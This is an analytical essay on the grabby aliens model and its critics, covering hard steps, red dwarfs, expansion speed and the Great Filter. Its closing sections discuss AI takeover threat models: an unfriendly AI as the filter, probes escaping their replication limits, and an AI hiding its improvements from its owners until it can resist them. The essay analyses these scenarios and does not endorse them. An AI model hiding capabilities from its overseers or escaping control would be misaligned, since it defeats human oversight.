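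Hanson told LessWrong readers that humanity is bound to be unusual in some ways, and that no theory can explain them all. That is true, but by the same argument, humanity's early date would need no explanation either. The better defence is that to ask when civilizations begin, one should count civilizations rather than people. This is reasonable, but no observation supports it over the alternatives. Anyone who rejects it must also give up the model's dates and the main argument that grabby aliens exist, unless they accept SIA, which supports such aliens for a different reason. They can still accept that if grabby civilizations are common, an empty sky means that those civilizations expand quickly.

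### Could there have been no hard steps?

Hanson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) have since proposed an alternative with no hard steps. Their paper, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, appeared in *Science Advances* in February 2025 and considered five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans.

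People usually think these steps were hard because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offered other explanations, including that some steps may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them.

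The first organisms to take a step may also have prevented others from repeating it, by using up resources or changing the environment. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Carter had found it hard to explain why humanity appeared so late if evolution was easy. Mills and colleagues answered that Earth's air had too little oxygen for humans until recently. It held almost no oxygen for the first half of the planet's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's level to live in a place permanently, and open fires need about 88 percent. On these figures, the atmosphere has suited humans for only the last 9 percent of Earth's history.

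In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied that this does not explain the timing of the steps. They are spread roughly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is about as long as the time life on Earth has left. He thought this would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. Mills and colleagues agreed that the spacing looks like what the theory predicts. The gaps between their five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

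This evidence is weaker than both sides suggest. Carter's theory predicts that the gaps are equal on average, not that the actual gaps are equal. If five hard steps happened at random times, the longest of the four gaps between them would be at most three times as long as the shortest only about one time in ten. The actual steps are, if anything, too evenly spaced. The time remaining is not very surprising either, because humans arrived in roughly the last fifth of Earth's habitable period, and a random date in that period would fall there one time in five.

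Mills and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the hard-steps theory, and they acknowledged that if the rise of oxygen was itself unlikely, it would be a geological hard step. But if there were no hard steps, biological or geological, the model would lose its power law and most of its motivation. Civilizations would appear once their planets were ready, so it would hardly matter that some planets stay habitable for trillions of years longer. Humanity would no longer look especially early, and the model would not need a deadline to explain humanity's timing.

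With a compromise of one or two hard steps, which was Carter's first estimate, the model would still work, but its power would be below the team's plausible range of 3 to 12. Grabby civilizations would then be further apart, and humanity would wait longer to meet one.

### Are red dwarfs habitable?

Red dwarfs make up about three-quarters of all stars. In *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, Kipping (2021) calculated that they are about five times as numerous as stars like the Sun and live about 20 times as long. If intelligent life arises slowly and equally easily around both types, only about one civilization in a hundred should arise around a star like ours.

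David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, later combined this puzzle with humanity's early date in *Solar Hegemony* (2025). He simulated a million stars and compared several explanations for both facts. The hypothesis that small stars never produce observers predicted both facts about 1,600 times better than luck did (a Bayes factor of about 1,600). In a joint model that also allowed planets to become uninhabitable before their stars died, stars needed at least 0.45 times the Sun's mass to produce observers, with 95 percent confidence. That limit would exclude about three-quarters of all stars. When Kipping assumed that planets stay habitable for 10 billion years, the minimum fell to 0.34 times the Sun's mass.

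Kipping also tested a universal deadline like the one in the grabby aliens model. It did about 70 times worse than the hypothesis that small stars are barren, because a deadline does not explain why our star is so large. But the date of Kipping's deadline was unknown and could be as late as 310 billion years after the Big Bang, while Hanson's would come within the next several billion years. By then, the long lives of red dwarfs would still have made little difference. Their main advantage would be their number, and about one civilization in six would have a star like ours. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a 2024 post, Hanson called the size of our star "modestly surprising", which seems about right.

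Kipping's simulation assumes that every planet needs 3 billion years to develop observers, then counts each suitable star equally for as long as its planets stay habitable. It doesn't include the hard-steps power law, and if there were many hard steps, his mass limit would not be enough to solve the puzzle. By the formula he used, a star with 0.45 times the Sun's mass lives for about 124 billion years. If its planets stayed habitable throughout, six hard steps would make them millions of times as likely as Earth to produce a civilization, and humanity would still look extremely early.

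A limit on how long planets stay habitable is therefore essential. Kipping favoured a limit of 10 billion years, partly because geologists expect Earth to stay geologically active for about that long. With that limit and a power of 6, by the 2021 paper's own figures, about a tenth of advanced life would have appeared by now, so the date of humanity's appearance hardly needs aliens to explain it.

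Hanson still thinks that ocean worlds around small stars could avoid many of the problems that astronomers worry about. Nobody has shown that he is wrong, but there is also no evidence that these planets can support advanced life for tens of billions of years, as his argument requires. Of the four objections, this one weakens the case for grabby aliens most with the fewest assumptions, because it is compatible with hard steps and random draws and still removes most of the surprise at humanity's early date. It shows that this date gives little reason to believe in grabby aliens, though they could still exist.

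A Bayes factor also does not account for how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand. Kipping noted that someone might strongly favour a universe where every star has inhabitants, because it would contain far more observers. This preference is essentially SIA, and if strong enough it could outweigh his factor of 1,600, but Kipping left the matter to philosophers.

### Near-light speeds and the empty sky

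In a 2024 video, which Hanson quoted at length, Kipping called the aliens' speed a "Get Out of Jail Free card". Aliens traveling at nearly the speed of light would arrive with almost no warning, so he thought no experiment could refute the model, even in principle. He preferred the simpler explanation that red dwarfs have no observers and that civilizations, for whatever reason, never expand aggressively.

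Hanson replied that the team had inferred the high speed from the empty sky, not assumed it. He added that engineers will learn how fast ships can travel long before we meet any aliens. If life like ours develops easily, the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe should have produced an enormous number of civilizations, and Kipping's alternative would require almost all of them to stay home. Hanson found it easier to believe that planets like Earth are extremely rare, or that life usually gets stuck at an early stage.

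This is a good reply to Kipping's full story, but not to the simpler explanation that the sky is empty because there are no grabby aliens. That explanation guarantees an empty sky, whereas many civilizations in the model's simulations do see aliens. The empty sky is therefore mild evidence against grabby aliens, by a factor of at least four if they expand at half the speed of light and about two at three-quarters. An argument from humanity's early date could easily outweigh this evidence, but only if that argument is strong.

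The astrophysicist Avi Loeb objected that the expansion speed would require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that the aliens could be millions or billions of years ahead of us, and that humans already have promising designs for travel at 15 percent of the speed of light. Those designs don't help him much, because 15 percent is less than half the lowest expansion speed that fits reasonably well with our seeing no aliens. A ship moving at three-quarters of the speed of light has about 45 times as much kinetic energy as it would at 15 percent. The ships would also have to travel faster than the frontier, because they would stop along the way to gather resources and build.

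Still, nobody has shown that such speeds are impossible, and Loeb's objection suggests a way to test the model. If engineers found that nothing could travel between galaxies faster than a fifth of the speed of light, grabby civilizations as common as the model requires should be visible to most new civilizations. The fact that we haven't seen any would then count heavily against the model, unless we have failed to recognise them.

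### What astronomers could look for

The most direct support for the model would be a large region of altered galaxies or, if the changes are subtle, the long circular borders that Hanson and colleagues predicted. Careful surveys that found no such borders would rule out slow aliens who leave faint traces, but not fast ones whose light has not reached us.

Planets around other stars offer more practical tests. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that the two innermost planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 have no atmosphere, though the data on a more distant one are inconclusive. If most planets of small stars are airless, the date of humanity's appearance will look ordinary. Signs of complex life on such planets would make that date much more puzzling and strengthen the case for a deadline. Simple life would be weaker evidence, since the hard steps might come later.

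Mills and colleagues proposed testing for hard steps by examining the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is hard, few of these planets should show any sign of it. If life begins easily but photosynthesis is hard, many should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth, and very few should have much oxygen. If there are no hard steps, both oxygen and signs of technology should be common on older planets. Finding oxygen on most old Earth-like planets would eliminate at least two of the five candidate hard steps, but it would not rule out hard steps after photosynthesis.

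## What the model implies for the Great Filter, humanity's future and AI

Any hard steps in Earth's history belong to the part of the Great Filter that humanity has already passed. The rest is whatever stops civilizations like ours from becoming grabby. The model's three parameters don't measure this remaining part, so Hanson and colleagues used a fourth number, R, the ratio of quiet civilizations to grabby ones. They assumed every grabby civilization grows out of a quiet one, so 1/R is the chance that a quiet civilization gives rise to a grabby one.

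### Alien signals or a human future

In the March 2021 Overcoming Bias post *SETI Optimism is Human Future Pessimism*, Hanson pointed out that people who hope to detect alien signals soon need a high R, while people who hope humanity will spread through space need a low one. The model puts grabby civilizations at about one per million galaxies, so quiet ones can be common enough for astronomers to detect their signals soon only if there are a great many for each grabby one. Hanson granted that our descendants might choose not to expand, but in many of the futures where they don't, they have died out or something has permanently limited them.

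For the middle power of 6, Hanson and colleagues calculated that R must exceed 1,000 before we should expect even one quiet civilization to be active anywhere on our past light cone, where its light could be reaching us now. R must exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one to have ever existed in our galaxy, and 10 million before we should expect one to be active there now.

The last figure is so high because it assumes that a quiet civilization lasts only a million years. If the chance of advanced life grows as the sixth power of time, only about one in 2,300 of the civilizations that have ever arisen began in the past million years. Civilizations that last a tenth as long would need an R ten times higher. Beacons that outlive their builders would lower the requirement, but even if they lasted forever it would fall only to 10,000, the figure for a civilization that existed at any time.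 All these thresholds assume that grabby civilizations expand at the speed of light. At half that speed they would be closer together, and the threshold for a quiet civilization ever having existed in our galaxy would fall to about 1,250.

Hanson saw three possible reasons to stay hopeful about finding alien signals: the grabby aliens model is wrong, civilizations or their relics last a very long time, or humanity has almost no chance of expanding. He thought all three unlikely, but he did not oppose paying for searches, since science funds many projects that will probably fail.

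Hanson also ran two Twitter polls about R, the ratio of quiet to "loud" (grabby) civilizations. The first asked for R directly, and the median answer was about 2,500, which implies that a civilization has about a 0.04 percent chance of becoming loud. The second asked for the chance that humanity gives rise to a loud civilization within 10 million years, and the median answer was about 40 percent, equivalent to an R of about 2.5. Both answers can be right only if humanity is a thousand times as likely to expand as the average quiet civilization, and Hanson knew of no reason to think so. The 2021 paper mentions only the second, more optimistic poll.

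### How Loeb misread the ratio

The thresholds are easy to misread as a forecast. Avi Loeb wrote that R must be over 10,000 for even one alien civilization to have existed in our galaxy, and concluded that humanity's chance of becoming grabby is below one in 10,000. This follows only if such a civilization has existed. Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* that if the galaxy has always been empty apart from us, 10,000 is an upper bound on R, and humanity's chance might be high. David Kipping had also said that Hanson predicted a chance of one in 10,000. Hanson answered that the team had worked out what different values of R would imply but had not estimated R.

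Hanson's bound is soft. If R were exactly 10,000, we would expect one other civilization in the galaxy's history on average, with about a 37 percent chance of none. If R were 30,000, the chance of none would be about 5 percent. An empty galaxy would therefore make values far above 10,000 unlikely, but it would fit an R of 5,000 almost as well as an R of 2. Searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars, so no one has shown that it is empty.

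### The case for a filter ahead

SIA is the rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. Hanson and colleagues note that it favours larger values of R, in proportion to R. They cite Katja Grace, who argued in 2010 that SIA implies the filter is in our future, and S. Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord, who applied SIA in 2021 to estimates of human survival.

To see how strong this effect is, suppose you start with even odds between the two poll answers, an R of 2.5 and an R of 2,500. Your estimate of humanity's chance of becoming grabby is then about 20 percent. Because the model fixes the number of grabby civilizations, the higher R means a thousand times as many quiet ones, and so a thousand times as many chances for someone in your position to exist. SIA therefore shifts the odds to a thousand to one for the higher R, and your estimate drops below 0.1 percent.

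This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to defend the model with SIA. Tristan Cook found that SIA makes it almost certain that grabby aliens exist, but it also implies that humanity will probably not become grabby. Strong evidence that our galaxy has always been empty would reduce the problem, because SIA would then favor higher values of R only up to around 10,000. Someone who rejects SIA can keep their earlier estimate of R, but then has to rely on the argument from humanity's early date, despite its weaknesses.

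### What could stop humanity from expanding

Hanson's views on the future start from competition. He argued in *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998) that the colonists who are best at reaching the frontier end up occupying it, whatever most colonists want. If nothing can travel faster than light, this selection may eventually determine how frontier colonists behave, including how long they stay in one place, how many "seeds" they launch and how fast the seeds travel.

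A strong government could prevent this by never letting anyone leave the solar system. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson noted that human organisations have kept growing, and he expected much stronger global governance over the coming centuries. Such a government might limit population growth, economic competition and changes in people's values. Independent colonies around other stars could ignore its rules and later come back as rivals, so it would be tempted to ban them. Hanson told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a central power could probably control the whole solar system, but that if the solar system were divided among a thousand independent governments, any one of them could allow a ship to leave.

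Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, written a few years after the grabby aliens model, describes four possible outcomes: free colonists settle other stars, a catastrophe permanently ends civilization on Earth, colonists leave but remain under Earth's control, or a permanent world government keeps everyone at home. Hanson considered the last the main danger and the largest part of the filter still ahead. He expected the trend towards world government to continue even if AIs with human-level abilities came to dominate society.

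The ban would have to hold for a very long time, since Hanson says Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years. A single group that escaped and kept expanding would defeat it. A reader of the earlier post noted that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. If world government were the only filter left and R were 2,500, all but one in 2,500 civilizations would have to set up such a government and never let a colony slip away. If R were 10, only nine in ten would have to do so. World government could therefore be a real obstacle for humanity, but it is hard to believe that it produces the very high values of R that searches for alien signals need.

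Hanson considered the third ending "crazy hard" to achieve, because Earth would have to control colonists many light years away. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) discusses using superintelligent surveillance aboard every probe to prevent "galactic anarchy". If that worked, a government would not have to choose between expansion and control. A civilization that expanded under such surveillance could still be grabby, because the model's definition does not require freedom. Hanson counts the third ending as part of the filter, but it would not necessarily raise R.

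Hanson gave catastrophe a smaller role, since he expected life to recover even from very large disasters and thought a full-scale nuclear war today would not permanently end civilization. Existential risk had also come up in his March 2020 debate with Zvi Mowshowitz about variolation, when a listener asked why effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, should work on a disease that might kill a couple of percent of humanity. Hanson agreed that the coronavirus would not end the world, but argued that the habits and methods people developed in this pandemic would be their main resources in a worse one. Mowshowitz thought the virus came closer to an existential risk than the question implied. He said it might lead to a war between the United States and China or a collapse of civil order, and that if immunity was brief, the world could not afford to shut down its economy every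 year. Immunity did turn out to be incomplete, but none of those disasters followed.

Hanson expected humanity to leave very little behind if it stayed quiet. In "Non-Grabby Legacies", reprinted in *Our Future*, he imagined grabby aliens arriving in about a billion years and looking for human remains. They would want to study humanity because they would soon meet other grabby civilizations and would have few examples of alien life to learn from. Anything on Earth's surface would probably be gone, but objects on the Moon or Mars might survive, and people could leave stores of data there. People could also send signals ahead, perhaps to help two grabby civilizations know what to expect before they meet. Hanson doubted that readers would find this legacy exciting, and suggested that they work out how to become grabby instead.

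### Could AI explain the silent sky?

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) describes a proposal by Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, that advanced AI is the Great Filter because it limits how long technological civilizations last. Hanson had objected to this idea earlier, saying that the disaster that might lie ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

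Gregory Lewis developed the remark into an argument in a 2012 forum post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, which also appears on his site as *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). If many civilizations reached our level and AI then destroyed them, their AIs should be spreading across the universe. We would see them, or they would already have wiped us out. So the more confident we are that most of the filter lies ahead, the less we should expect AI takeover to be the main danger, and vice versa. Lewis added that AI could still be very dangerous if intelligent life is extremely rare. In that case, we would see no alien AIs because civilizations so seldom get far enough to build one.

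One commenter answered that we would not see an AI that expanded fast enough. At 99.9 percent of the speed of light, it would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind its own light. This selection effect, which the grabby aliens model later used, weakens Hanson's remark about visibility. Another commenter replied that if such AIs were common, they would have filled space long ago, and nearly all civilizations with empty skies would have lived much earlier than we do. The grabby aliens model avoids this problem because expanding civilizations in it are so rare that they are only now filling the universe.

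An AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would itself be a grabby civilization, so it would lower R, whereas a filter raises it. For AI to be the filter, it would have to destroy civilizations or stop them from expanding, and then almost never expand itself. It might start a war that destroyed the AI too, or have goals that need few resources. Either could happen sometimes, but an R of 1,000 would require some such outcome 999 times out of 1,000. A low R is also not necessarily good news for humans, since the "descendants" who expand might be the machines that replaced us.

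*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the lack of visible alien activity is reassuring, because if AI could take over here, it has probably done so in countless other places, and we should see stars suddenly brighten, dim or disappear. But the fact that life arose on Earth doesn't tell us how often it arises elsewhere, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it. If there is one grabby civilization for every thousand galaxies the size of the Milky Way, there need not be any such stars nearby, however dangerous AI is.

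### Machines that expand quietly

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev (2026) questioned whether expanding machines would be visible at all. He was responding partly to Garrett and partly to Sergey Popov, who had argued in May 2026 that rational AIs would see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev agreed about empires but thought some civilizations would still want backups of their knowledge and living things around other stars. Such backups take few resources once machines can build and repair themselves away from their home planet, a stage he guessed humanity might reach in 50 to 200 years.

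A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million years. There are about 10,000 stars within 100 light years, so launching one probe a year would cover them in 10,000 years. Because the probes would use little energy, make few copies of themselves and stay dormant most of the time, Ivliev suggested looking for small, inactive machines on the Moon and asteroids. The paper nonetheless concludes that no civilization old enough to have reached us has ever developed the ability to send such probes, because that is simpler than supposing all of them hid.

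If Ivliev is right that expansion is usually this discreet, we can infer little from an empty sky about how fast aliens travel. Quiet probes that left other planets alone would be a bigger problem for the model. They would not stop new civilizations from arising, so there would be no deadline to explain why humanity appeared so early.

Expansion might not stay quiet, however. Ivliev's probes limit their own copying, and they can be audited locally and shut down. Over millions of years, any line of probes that escaped those limits would spread faster and use more of what it found. Hanson described this kind of selection in 1998. Keeping every probe within its limits resembles the problem that Hanson's world government faces, but is harder because the probes have already left. Ivliev's calculation also includes the energy that a backup requires but omits the risk that the backup becomes a rival.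 Hanson's rulers would refuse to launch one because of that risk.

### Hanson on AI takeover and artificial descendants

Hanson has long doubted that one AI will suddenly overtake the world, the subject of his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky. On the podcast Bankless in early 2023, shortly after Yudkowsky had told its hosts that AI would kill everyone, Hanson listed what such a takeover requires. An AI must try to improve itself and find a single improvement large enough for it to outdo all other AIs combined. That improvement must work across a very wide range of tasks and keep producing gains, perhaps until the system is ten billion times better. The system's owners must fail to notice what is happening until it can hide from them or resist them. Along the way, it must turn from a tool into an agent with its own plans, and its goals must change a great deal. Hanson considered these assumptions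 somewhat unlikely individually and very unlikely together. He also complained that people who tell such stories assume AIs have no conflicts with one another.

The list describes one scenario fairly, but its items are not independent. Seven independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, would all hold less than 1 percent of the time. But a system that had found a huge and broad improvement would also be much better at hiding it, as Hanson acknowledged, so the real probability could be a good deal higher. AIs could also take over without any sudden leap, if many of them gradually gained power together.

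By December 2026, two items on the list no longer looked unusual. Hanson had said that most AI systems are not agents, and that attempts to have them improve themselves usually don't work very well. The leading models now routinely work as agents, write most of the code at the companies that develop them and do a growing share of those companies' research. His doubts about a single runaway system have held up better. Several companies have models of similar strength, and none has found an improvement that left all the others far behind. That is some evidence for his picture of many competing AIs, though a larger leap is still possible.

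Hanson also differs from many people who worry about AI in what he counts as a loss. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that our distant descendants will almost certainly be artificial and made in factories, and may be AIs or computer copies of human brains. He expected selection to give them different values from ours, so that they would care much more about the far future and consciously want descendants, whereas humans mostly evolved to want sex and other things that lead to children. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicted that artificial life would probably begin to dominate "in a few centuries" and that natural selection would then speed up greatly. AI's progress since then makes that timeline look slow. If artificial life arrives sooner, it may arrive before any world government is strong enough to keep it on Earth.
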